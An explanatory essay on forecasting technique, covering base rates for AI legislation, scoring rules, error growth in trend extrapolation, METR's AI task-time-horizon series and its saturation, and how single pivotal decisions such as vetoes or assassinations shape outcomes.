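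The two federal rates conflict less than they seem to. If each of 150 AI bills had independently had the same 1.4% chance of passing as an ordinary measure in that Congress, there would still have been a 12% chance that none passed. Congress has since passed at least one AI bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which is listed as enacted in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a tracker of selected topics. The state class is harder to defend because state legislatures have their own rules and politics, but it contains many more AI laws.

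A practical test for a usable base rate is to compute the rate under several reasonable reference classes and compare the results. As a rule of thumb, a question passes if the rates are within about a factor of two, fails if they differ tenfold, and partly passes if the difference is in between. The comparison should use the rarer outcome, since 99% and 99.9% look similar but imply a tenfold difference in the chance of failure. Steinhardt's question about Biden passes, with rates of 8% to 16% for an early departure. The FRONTIER Act question fails if the state class counts as reasonable and partly passes if it does not.

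Some differences between classes depend on facts a forecaster can look up. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, tracked bills through three Congresses, starting in 2017. Of the senators' bills that got past committee, 21% to 29% became law on their own, about ten times the rate for all measures. A forecaster should therefore move a bill into this class once it clears committee. However, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

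The counts can mislead. Washington Monthly pointed out that members of Congress introduce many bills only to make a political point, and often introduce the same proposal several times, so the overall rate understates a serious bill's chances. Volden and Wiseman found that Congress increasingly puts the text of one bill into another. In the 2021–22 Congress, another 18% of the Senate bills that got beyond committee became law as part of other bills.

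For a typical state AI bill, the classes give much closer rates. MultiState's figures give 16% for 2024 and 12% for 2025. The Wilder School counted 142 approvals among 888 bills from 2019 to 2024, again 16%. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers a narrower set of 210 bills that could affect private companies, of which 20, or about 9.5%, passed. These counts probably share many bills, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate samples would be. Rates also vary widely by state. New York approved only 3 of its 128 AI bills, while Utah approved 89% of its bills.

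Forecasters who are free to choose a reference class can pick one that gives the answer they want. Steinhardt describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. The article placed Trump among candidates who attract media attention but "could never be president", a class with no winners by definition. Steinhardt recommends using the simplest classes available, or averaging over many. When the rates are far apart, the result depends heavily on the method of averaging. The ordinary average of the three rates for the FRONTIER Act is about 5%, while the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 2.6%. *A Guide to Making an Initial Forecast* (Tolchard, 2022) instead keeps the whole range as an anchor and then adjusts for what is special about the case.

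### Why "nothing will change" scores well and then fails

Most dramatic events are rare in any one year, so predicting no change is usually right. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or other large catastrophe, or about one every 50 years. Until the catastrophe happens, people who forecast 2% each year will usually have a worse record than those who forecast zero.

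The Brier score barely separates the two forecasts. The 2% forecast scores worse than a forecast of zero by only 0.0004 in each quiet year, and better by about 0.04 in the year of the catastrophe. At a 2% annual risk, there is an 82% chance of ten quiet years in a row (0.98 to the tenth power), which would leave the person who ignored the risk ahead after a decade. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, the 2% forecast is better by only 0.02, with a total of 0.98 against 1.00. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them much more sharply. In the catastrophe year, the 2% forecast gets a penalty of 3.9 and the forecast of zero gets an infinite one.

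Small yearly chances add up over longer periods. If an event has the same independent chance p each year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 22% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18% | 40% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 72% |

The same arithmetic applies when things can change in many ways. If ten independent kinds of upheaval each have a 2% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one that year is 18%. Sempere worries that forecasters who practice on short-term questions learn that things change more slowly than people expect, and then apply that lesson to questions about decades.

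When the yearly chance of an event is uncertain, the chance of seeing at least one event grows more slowly over time than it would if the yearly chance were fixed, because each quiet year is evidence that the yearly chance is low. After ten quiet years, Laplace's rule gives the probability of ten more as 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, which cancels to 11/21. The chance of at least one event in those ten years is therefore 48%. Holding the yearly chance at 1/12 would make it 58%.

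### Past frequencies and trends

A base rate assumes that the future will resemble the past. In *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, Steinhardt calls this a zeroth-order forecast, and contrasts it with a first-order forecast, which assumes that a quantity will keep changing as it has been. In February 2020, a zeroth-order forecast would have been that hospitals would have about as many free intensive-care beds in late March as they had in February. Extending the recent trend in Covid cases gave a much better warning. Extending the trend in free beds would have helped less, because the number of free beds had hardly begun to change.

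Sometimes the zeroth-order forecast, which assumes that a number will stay the same, is the most accurate. Steinhardt asks students to guess how many people the United States deported in 2018, when many might have expected the president to change the figure greatly. The answer was 337,287, within 2% of the 2016 number. The number of people caught crossing the border was much less stable. To judge whether a government statistic will stay stable, Steinhardt would look at how much it has varied in the past and how much direct power the executive has over it.

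The number of new state AI laws has sometimes jumped and sometimes changed much less. It rose by 45% from 2024 to 2025 in MultiState's count. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) uses a separate count, which shows 121 new laws by July 1, 2025, and 109 by the same date in 2026. A forecast of no change would have been much closer than a forecast of another 45% rise, which would have given about 176. But a forecast of no change would have been far too low for laws on companion chatbots. Only two states passed them in 2025, and by July 2026 another 14 had passed such laws or similar ones.

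### When past cases stop being comparable

Beck advises forecasters to depart from the base rate when underlying conditions have changed dramatically, and gives US inflation as an example. Early in the pandemic, inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years, a rate of about 20%, but in none of the last 30, which gives 3% by Laplace's rule. Few of those years included anything like a pandemic, and Beck admits he stuck too closely to base rates and missed the surge that followed.

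Growing AI capability can change conditions in the same way. A record of harmless chatbots is weak evidence about systems that can carry out cyberattacks, and governments may treat the newer systems differently. Brennen notes that the Trump administration, which has opposed state regulation of the most advanced models, recently restricted or delayed the release of some on national-security grounds. A forecaster counting such interventions a few years earlier would have found very few.

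Laplace's rule can even give a falling estimate while the true risk is rising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious AI accident is 0.1% in the first year and doubles every year as systems improve. The first six years then have a 94% chance of passing without one. If the next three are also accident-free, the rule's estimate falls from 12.5% for year seven to 9% for year ten, while the true chance rises from 6.4% to 51%.

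The usual reply is that even a weak base rate is better than none, because without one people tend to judge by how well a story fits. In a 1973 experiment that Beck recounts, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants personality descriptions and asked them to judge who was an engineer. They told some participants that the descriptions came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Participants relied on the descriptions and largely ignored the proportions. Beck also cites evidence that forecasters who use base rates tend to be more accurate, and advises keeping the base rate when in doubt.

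Under the Brier score, this reply holds when the past is roughly comparable. If a bill's true chance is 2%, a forecaster who says 10% based on a poorly chosen reference class adds 0.0064 to the expected score, while one who says 50% because the sponsors seem impressive adds 0.23. But in the tenth year of the accident example, a forecaster who trusts the record and says 9% adds about 0.18, while one who says 50% out of ignorance adds almost nothing.

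## Is the time series long enough, and will it continue?

A count of past accidents may not reveal that a risk is doubling every year, but yearly measurements of the risk would, and a forecaster could extrapolate from them. The forecast's likely error depends partly on how many years the measurements cover, whether the causes of the trend persist, and whether anyone can still measure the risk when the forecast comes due.

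### How the error grows with distance

Many technologies have become cheaper by a roughly steady percentage each year, as computer chips did under Moore's law. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far ahead someone can safely extend such a trend. They modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift, and μ is the drift.

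The more common method, drawing a straight line through the past values, differs from a random walk in how it treats a surprise. Suppose solar panels are 20% cheaper this year than the trend implied. A forecaster using the straight line expects next year's price to be back near the line. In a random walk, the 20% difference is permanent, and next year's fall starts from the lower price. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the near future.

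To forecast τ years ahead with this model, a forecaster starts from the latest value and adds τ times the average of the last m yearly changes. Each of the next τ years brings a new shock, and together these add τσ² to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. It is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is σ²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake in every year of the forecast. Over τ years the mistake grows τ-fold, and its variance grows by a factor of τ². Adding the two parts gives

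variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose the shocks to a quantity have a σ of 0.5 doublings a year, and someone forecasts it five years ahead. The typical error (one standard deviation) depends on the length of the record as follows.

| Yearly changes in the record (m) | Variance from new shocks | Variance from the estimated drift | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 3.13 | a factor of 4.3 |
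| 6 | 1.25 | 1.04 | a factor of 2.9 |
| 30 | 1.25 | 0.21 | a factor of 2.3 |

With six yearly changes, for example, the total variance is 2.29. Its square root is 1.5 doublings, or a factor of 2.9, so about two-thirds of outcomes should fall between the forecast divided by 2.9 and the forecast times 2.9. Going from two changes to six reduces the error much more than going from six to thirty. Even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would typically miss by a factor of 2.2, because they couldn't predict the five new shocks.

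The two parts of the variance are equal when m equals τ. As a simple test, then, a record is long enough if it covers at least as many years as the forecast. If it covers fewer, most of the expected error comes from not knowing the growth rate. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has three growth figures, so it narrowly fails this test for a question about 2030.

Measuring more often does not make a record longer in this sense. The average yearly change depends only on the first and last values, because the values in between cancel. If the shocks are independent, sixty monthly figures from five years therefore estimate the drift no better than the first and last alone. They do give a better estimate of σ, which matters because forecasters rarely know it. When σ is estimated from the same m changes as the drift, the expected squared error, relative to the estimated σ², is larger by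 a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). With six changes, this raises the typical error in the example from a factor of 2.9 to 3.9. With three or fewer, the average of this relative squared error is infinite, so the record gives almost no idea of how wrong the forecast might be.

### Testing the formula on old technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available at some past date, then comparing the forecast with what happened. They started with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on five yearly changes in cost.

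The errors grew with distance much as the formula implies, but they were larger than independent shocks would produce. Good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year, so that the yearly change becomes μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁. Here vₜ is the new shock and θ is the fraction that carries over. If the new shocks have variance s², the forecast error has variance

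s²[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

which reduces to the simple formula when θ is zero. A θ of 0.63 matched the size of the errors well at every distance up to 20 years. If the yearly changes in the worked example keep the same overall standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, this θ raises the typical error from a factor of 4.3 to 5.6 with two changes, from 2.9 to 3.9 with six, and from 2.3 to 3.0 with thirty. The right correction is uncertain, because averaging estimates from the separate technologies gave a θ of only 0.25.

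The choice of technologies probably makes the results look somewhat better than a real forecaster's would. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting partway through the record would not have known which technologies to leave out.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The cost of milk fell by about 2% a year, with a σ of about 2%. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year, and a typical shock was a factor of 2.3. For DRAM, a type of computer memory, σ was about 0.55 doublings a year, close to the value in the worked example. If AI follows the same pattern, the trends in its fastest-moving measures will also be the hardest to extrapolate.

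A forecaster can also use the model to answer yes-or-no questions. Farmer and Lafond, for example, gave a probability of roughly 5% that the price of solar panels in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level. The price of coal, by contrast, has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without any long-term trend, so even this very long record supports only a forecast of no change, with wide error bars.

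Switching to another kind of trend may do little to reduce forecast error. Under Wright's law, costs fall with the total amount produced instead of with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law with forecasts from time trends and found that in the vast majority of cases both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that either is right. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking.

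A technology's share of a market can't keep growing by a steady percentage forever. Mayland's six doublings take the driverless share of ride-hailing trips to 17.3%, and another three would take it past 100%. Such shares usually follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, fitted S-curves to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and tested them on held-back data. The forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual values, even when they started at 5% of the eventual level and extended decades ahead.

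That accuracy is impressive, but it applies to technologies that reached maturity. A forecaster looking at a technology with 5% adoption today does not know whether it will mature. The uncertainty can also be large for technologies that are already succeeding. For solar power in 2050, the 90% interval runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16.

### When the odds themselves change

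*Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, by Hendry and Mizon, distinguishes three kinds of unpredictability. Intrinsic unpredictability is ordinary chance within a known distribution, as with dice. Instance unpredictability arises when extreme outcomes have a small chance of occurring each year, and nobody can know when the next one will come or how large it will be. The paper cites a count of 84 falls of more than 10% in consumption per person, in 21 countries over about 150 years. Wars caused most of them. Extrinsic unpredictability arises when the distribution itself shifts without warning, so the odds a forecaster has worked out no longer apply.

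In the first year, a shift in the mean can look just like an extreme draw. After a shift, the surprises continue because outcomes gather around a new mean, whereas independent extreme draws rarely occur in a row. For any distribution with a finite variance, an outcome at least ten standard deviations from the mean has a chance of at most 1 in 100, so two independent ones in a row have a chance of at most 1 in 10,000. Several misses in the same direction are therefore good evidence of a shift, but the forecast has already failed by the time they can be observed.

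The random walk allows for a single year of unusual growth, since each shock moves the level permanently, but not for a lasting change in the drift. Before the Industrial Revolution, income per person grew by a fraction of a percent a year, and in rich countries it now grows by about 2%. Centuries of earlier records would not have helped anyone foresee this change. Other rates have been very stable. According to Hendry and Mizon, the average age of death in rich countries has risen by about "a weekend a week" since around 1860, apart from the First World War and the flu epidemic that followed.

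Explaining a shift afterwards is usually much easier than forecasting it. Hendry (2011) points out that adding the cause of a past shift to a model can greatly improve its fit without improving its forecasts, if nobody can forecast the cause. For example, an analyst can now explain the faster growth of AI records since 2024 by the arrival of reasoning models. An analyst in 2023 would have needed to foresee when they would arrive and how well they would work.

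Farmer and Lafond have a reasonable answer to this worry. Their data contain several clear breaks, which they did not try to model, and their results include the errors from those breaks. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. In effect, they treat trend breaks as having a base rate across technologies. How much this reassures an AI forecaster depends on whether those technologies are a good reference class for AI, and most of them are industrial chemicals with much slower trends than AI's.

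A possible break also affects how much of the record a forecaster should use. Suppose growth sped up by one doubling a year two years ago. If a forecaster averages the last six yearly changes, only two come from the faster period, so the estimated drift is too low by two-thirds of a doubling a year. Over five years, the forecast falls short by 3.3 doublings, a factor of ten. Using only the last two changes removes this bias but leads to the larger random error shown in the table.

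If growth sped up by only a quarter of a doubling a year, a forecast from the six-year average would be 0.8 doublings too low after five years, but it would still be more accurate overall than one from the two-year average. With σ at 0.5, the two are equally accurate when the change is about 0.43 doublings a year. A forecaster who suspects a large break should therefore use a shorter window, even though its estimate is noisier.

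### The length of task that AI can complete

This choice has mattered a good deal for one of the most widely shared time series in AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR then runs each AI model on every task six times and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

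chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one-half. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The new tasks changed the recent trend considerably. The last column of the table shows the horizon each growth rate would produce after a year, starting from 5.3 hours (320 minutes), METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model.

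| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon after another year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole series, from 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 92 hours |

The longest window and the shortest give forecasts that differ almost fivefold after only one year. The figure for the whole series hardly changed when METR introduced new tasks, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models before 2023. The new tasks did change the estimates for later models. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. These revisions made the trend line through the later models steeper, although the models themselves had not changed.

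It is harder to tell whether AI progress itself sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures. It finds the speedup concentrated in programming and mathematics, where labs can easily check answers and reward good ones in training. Another measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break in the trend reliably.

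Part of the faster growth may also come from measuring the horizon in human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, which could have made growth look faster than it was. The easy range can't explain why the horizon kept growing quickly after the models had passed it.

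The human times are uncertain too, but this affects the growth rate less than it affects the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low, yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down on a logarithmic scale, but its slope stays the same. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the slope, but this is untested.

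### A forecast that aged quickly

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. Because the trend might have sped up, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40.

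That range is fairly wide for a forecast less than a year ahead. If Cotra's uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation was about 0.8 or 0.9 doublings. But on February 20, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours. By March 5, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

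The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on the individual results. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

There was also a causal argument that growth would slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts that it will ease in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of the labs' computing budgets. Labs can increase a small part of a budget tenfold much more easily than a large part. Forecasters need this kind of reasoning to anticipate a trend break, although the date of a slowdown is harder to predict than the slowdown itself.

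### When the tasks become too easy

The wide interval for Opus 4.6 came from a shortage of tasks that it could not do. The curve shows why this matters. Rearranging the formula gives

h = t × (successes/failures)^(1/β)

As an invented example, suppose β is 1 and a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person ten hours. If it solves 10, its estimated horizon is 10 hours, and one more success raises this to about 12. If it solves 18, the estimate is 90 hours, and one more success raises it to 190. If it solves all 20, there is no finite estimate. A single faulty task can therefore double a very strong model's estimated horizon while changing a weaker model's much less.

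The long tasks were also the least well measured. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. On May 8, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

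Cotra's January median of 24 hours was thus beyond what the tasks could measure, as was most of the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles. A rough calculation could have shown this in advance. Going from 5.3 hours to 16 takes 1.6 doublings, which is about 310 days at the slowest of METR's three growth rates and 140 at the fastest. At any of these rates, models would reach the suite's limit before the end of 2026. For other benchmarks, a forecaster can likewise divide the distance to the top of the scale by the current rate of improvement, and should be wary if the result is less than the time until the question resolves.

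The trend continued after the tasks first used to measure it were no longer adequate. On November 20, METR published new results on much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, states that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is about tenfold growth a year, so the expected slowdown had not yet appeared.

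If a working week is 40 hours, the result is close to the 37 hours given by extending the trend since 2023 for a year. Extending the trend from the whole series gave about half as much, and extending the trend since 2024 gave more than twice as much. Forty hours is also Cotra's original 80th percentile, but it is well short of the revised guess of over 100 hours, with about six weeks of the year left. These comparisons are approximate because the new tasks differ from those behind the earlier forecasts.

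The longer tasks also do not show how well AI handles work that a computer cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". A forecaster can still extend the trend for tasks with checkable answers, but has a much shorter record for tasks that depend on judgment.

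## Can one decision or accident flip the answer?

A long, steady record doesn't help a forecaster much if one person can change the answer next week. A pivotal decision is a single choice or accident that would change the answer if it went the other way. A governor's veto can be pivotal, and so can bad weather that makes a politician leave a room before a bomb explodes. The more an answer depends on such a decision, the more event-like the question should be, because the other influences on the answer cannot offset it.

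Taken literally, this definition covers far too many questions. A large enough war could stop the growth of data centers, but that doesn't make every question about electricity event-like. Forecasters need to measure how much a decision affects the answer and consider how likely the decision is to go either way.

### Measuring how much a decision matters

For a yes-or-no question, the simplest measure is the gap between the probability of "yes" if the decision goes one way and the probability if it goes the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI bill has a 40% chance of becoming law if a committee chair schedules a vote on it. If the chair doesn't, the chance is 2%, because the text might still pass inside another bill. The gap is 38 percentage points. If the chair has a 25% chance of scheduling the vote, the overall forecast is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 2% = 11.5%.

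For a quantity, the usual measure is the share of the total variance that the decision explains:

share = Var(E[Y|D]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the quantity, D is the decision, and E[Y|D] is the value the forecaster would expect for Y after learning how the decision went. Statisticians call this share the first-order Sobol index. It is 0 if the decision makes no difference to the expected value and 1 if the decision settles the answer.

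Suppose a forecaster expects a company's data centers to draw 5 gigawatts in 2030 if a state approves a new site and 3 gigawatts if it refuses. Other causes, such as chip deliveries, add a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt in either case. If approval and refusal are equally likely, the expected value is 4 gigawatts before the decision and moves up or down by 1 after it, so the decision contributes a variance of 1. The other causes also contribute 1, so the decision accounts for half the total variance. It matters much less to a forecast of the national total. If other causes give that total a standard deviation of 10 gigawatts, the decision accounts for only 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%, of the variance.

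When a decision has two possible outcomes, one with probability d, the numerator is d(1 − d) × gap². This also works for a yes-or-no question if Y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the AI bill, the numerator is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.38² = 0.027 and the total variance is 0.115 × 0.885 = 0.102, so the chair's decision explains 27% of the variance. A forecaster who knows the true probability should expect a Brier score equal to the total variance, so knowing the chair's decision would lower the expected score from 0.102 to 0.075.

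An unlikely event, such as a war, can change the forecast a lot but explain little of the variance in the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI will use more than 3% of US electricity in 2030 if there is no war, and no chance if there is one. If the war has a 0.1% chance of happening, it explains only about 0.15% of the variance, even though it would lower the forecast by 60 points. As a rule of thumb, a question is event-like on this marker if one decision explains more than half of the variance, and trend-like if no decision explains more than a tenth.

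Some of the variance in an outcome comes from how decisions combine. Suppose a merger requires two companies to agree, and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing. Each company's decision explains one-third of the variance. The last third comes from the combination, since one company's answer matters only if the other says yes. A forecaster who looks at decisions one at a time will miss this part, and should also consider what a small group of decision-makers could do together.

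### Decisions that are pivotal but predictable

A decision can have a large effect on the answer but add little uncertainty to the forecast, as when an official has already announced it. In the company's data center example, approval always adds 2 gigawatts, but its share of the variance depends on how likely approval is.

| Chance of approval | Variance from the decision | Variance from other causes | Decision's share |
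|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.36 | 1.00 | 26% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 1.00 | 4% |

Once approval is almost certain, the forecaster can assume the site will be approved and focus on chip deliveries and demand. The question is then trend-like, although the state could still refuse.

A yes-or-no question can be event-like and still be easy to forecast. Suppose a bill can become law only if the governor signs it, and the governor has promised a veto. A forecaster might give it a 2% chance of becoming law. The question is event-like because the answer depends on the governor's decision. The probability is 100% if the governor signs and 0% otherwise, so that decision explains all of the variance, but the total variance is only about 0.02. The forecaster mainly has to judge how often officials break such promises.

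### When luck decides whether a leader dies

The gap between branches can mislead a forecaster about cause and effect. Suppose a lab is more likely to delay its next model if its chief scientist resigns. The resignation is evidence of a delay but may not cause it, since trouble with the model could lead to both. To know whether a decision is pivotal, we need to know what would have happened if it alone had been different, and we usually observe only one branch.

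Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, got around this by studying assassination attempts on national leaders. Countries where someone tries to kill the leader differ from other countries; for example, they are more often at war. But once an assassin has fired a gun or set off a bomb, luck plays a large part in whether the leader dies. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded, because bad weather had ruled out flying back to Berlin and he had to catch a train. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Uganda's ruler, Idi Amin, and killed bystanders instead. Countries whose leaders survived can therefore show roughly what would have happened in the countries whose leaders died if those leaders had lived.

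Jones and Olken searched newspaper archives and found 298 assassination attempts on leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. Their main analysis used the 251 attempts in which the assassin used the weapon. Guns killed the leader about 30% of the time and explosives only 7%, so they controlled for the type of weapon. They also compared successful and failed attempts on eight features of the country and leader before the attack, including war, democracy and the leader's age. Only population differed significantly, and one such difference out of eight could easily be chance.

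When an autocrat died in an assassination attempt, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy by the following year than when the autocrat survived. Ten years after the attempt, it was 19 points more likely to be a democracy, though the difference had shrunk considerably by 20 years. Later changes of leader were also more likely to be lawful. In democracies, killing the leader had no detectable effect on the country's institutions. Jones and Olken suggest that elections, legislatures and courts limit what any one democratic leader can change.

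The results for war were mixed. Existing small conflicts were 33 percentage points more likely to intensify if the leader died. There was weak evidence that a leader's death helped end large wars, and it had no apparent effect on whether a new war began.

These effects are large, but they may explain only a small share of the variance. Suppose an autocracy has a 3% chance of becoming democratic after a failed attempt on its leader's life and a 16% chance after a successful one, which matches the 13-point gap. If one attempt in four succeeds, the leader's survival or death explains only about 5% of the variance in whether the country becomes democratic, because most autocracies stay autocracies either way. An accident can therefore change some countries' history without being the main thing a forecaster needs to know.

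Most assassination attempts fail. In a more speculative analysis, Jones and Olken compared attempts with similar years without one and found that a failed attempt may slightly reduce the chance of democracy. Averaged over successes and failures, an attempt on an autocrat raises the chance of democracy by only about three percentage points. A forecaster who hears that an attempt is coming should hardly change the central forecast but should allow for a wider range of outcomes.

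The difference between autocracies and democracies suggests checking who could block or reverse a decision in AI questions. A chief executive who controls the board is probably more pivotal than one who needs its consent. But the result for democracies is about a very broad outcome, whether a country stays democratic, and a democratic leader can easily be pivotal for a particular bill.

### How an event's causes connect

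Every event has causes, which have causes of their own. In a doctoral project at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Wendy Ham drew these as networks and simulated forecasting yes-or-no events from them. She explains in *Can We Predict Predictability?* that two features of a network influenced how well a forecaster could do. The first is link density, which is high if most of the causes depend on each other. The second is centralization, which is high if most of the links come from a few causes, as in a star-shaped network.

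A pivotal decision is roughly a hub of such a network, but a centralized network need not be hard to forecast. If one official's choice affects everything else, a forecaster may need to know little beyond how that official thinks, though misreading the official will make the whole forecast wrong. Ham also varied the forecaster's weaknesses, such as not knowing how the causes connect, having too little time to wait for news, and paying more attention to recent information. The most harmful weaknesses differed from network to network, so there was no single ranking of events by difficulty.

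Ham found that a forecaster needs only a general idea of how dense and centralized the network of causes is, not knowledge of each link. This would be valuable for new technologies, where base rates and long records are scarce. However, Ham tested the idea only in simulations and called testing it on real events the most important next step. Researchers can rarely observe the network, so Ham suggested starting with decisions inside an organization, where they might be able to see who influences whom.

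### AI outcomes that depended on one choice

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Two-thirds of each house could have overridden the veto, but the legislature had not overridden any governor in more than forty years. The bill's chance of becoming law was therefore close to 100 percentage points higher if Newsom signed it than if he vetoed it.

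The veto was partly predictable. Newsom vetoed about one in six of the bills that reached him that year, and earlier in September he had worried aloud that SB 1047 might have a chilling effect on the industry. A forecaster who heard this should have put the chance of a veto well above one in six. But Newsom had not announced a decision, and he signed most bills, so the outcome remained quite uncertain until the end.

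The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with decisions by a few officials. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk in February and March 2026. They also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic challenged parallel designations in two courts. On September 25, a federal appeals panel in Washington, D.C., upheld one of them 2–1.

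ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence to doubt whether the military could rely on Claude, given the model's built-in limits and an unresolved contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covers. If either judge in the majority had agreed with Henderson, Anthropic would have won.

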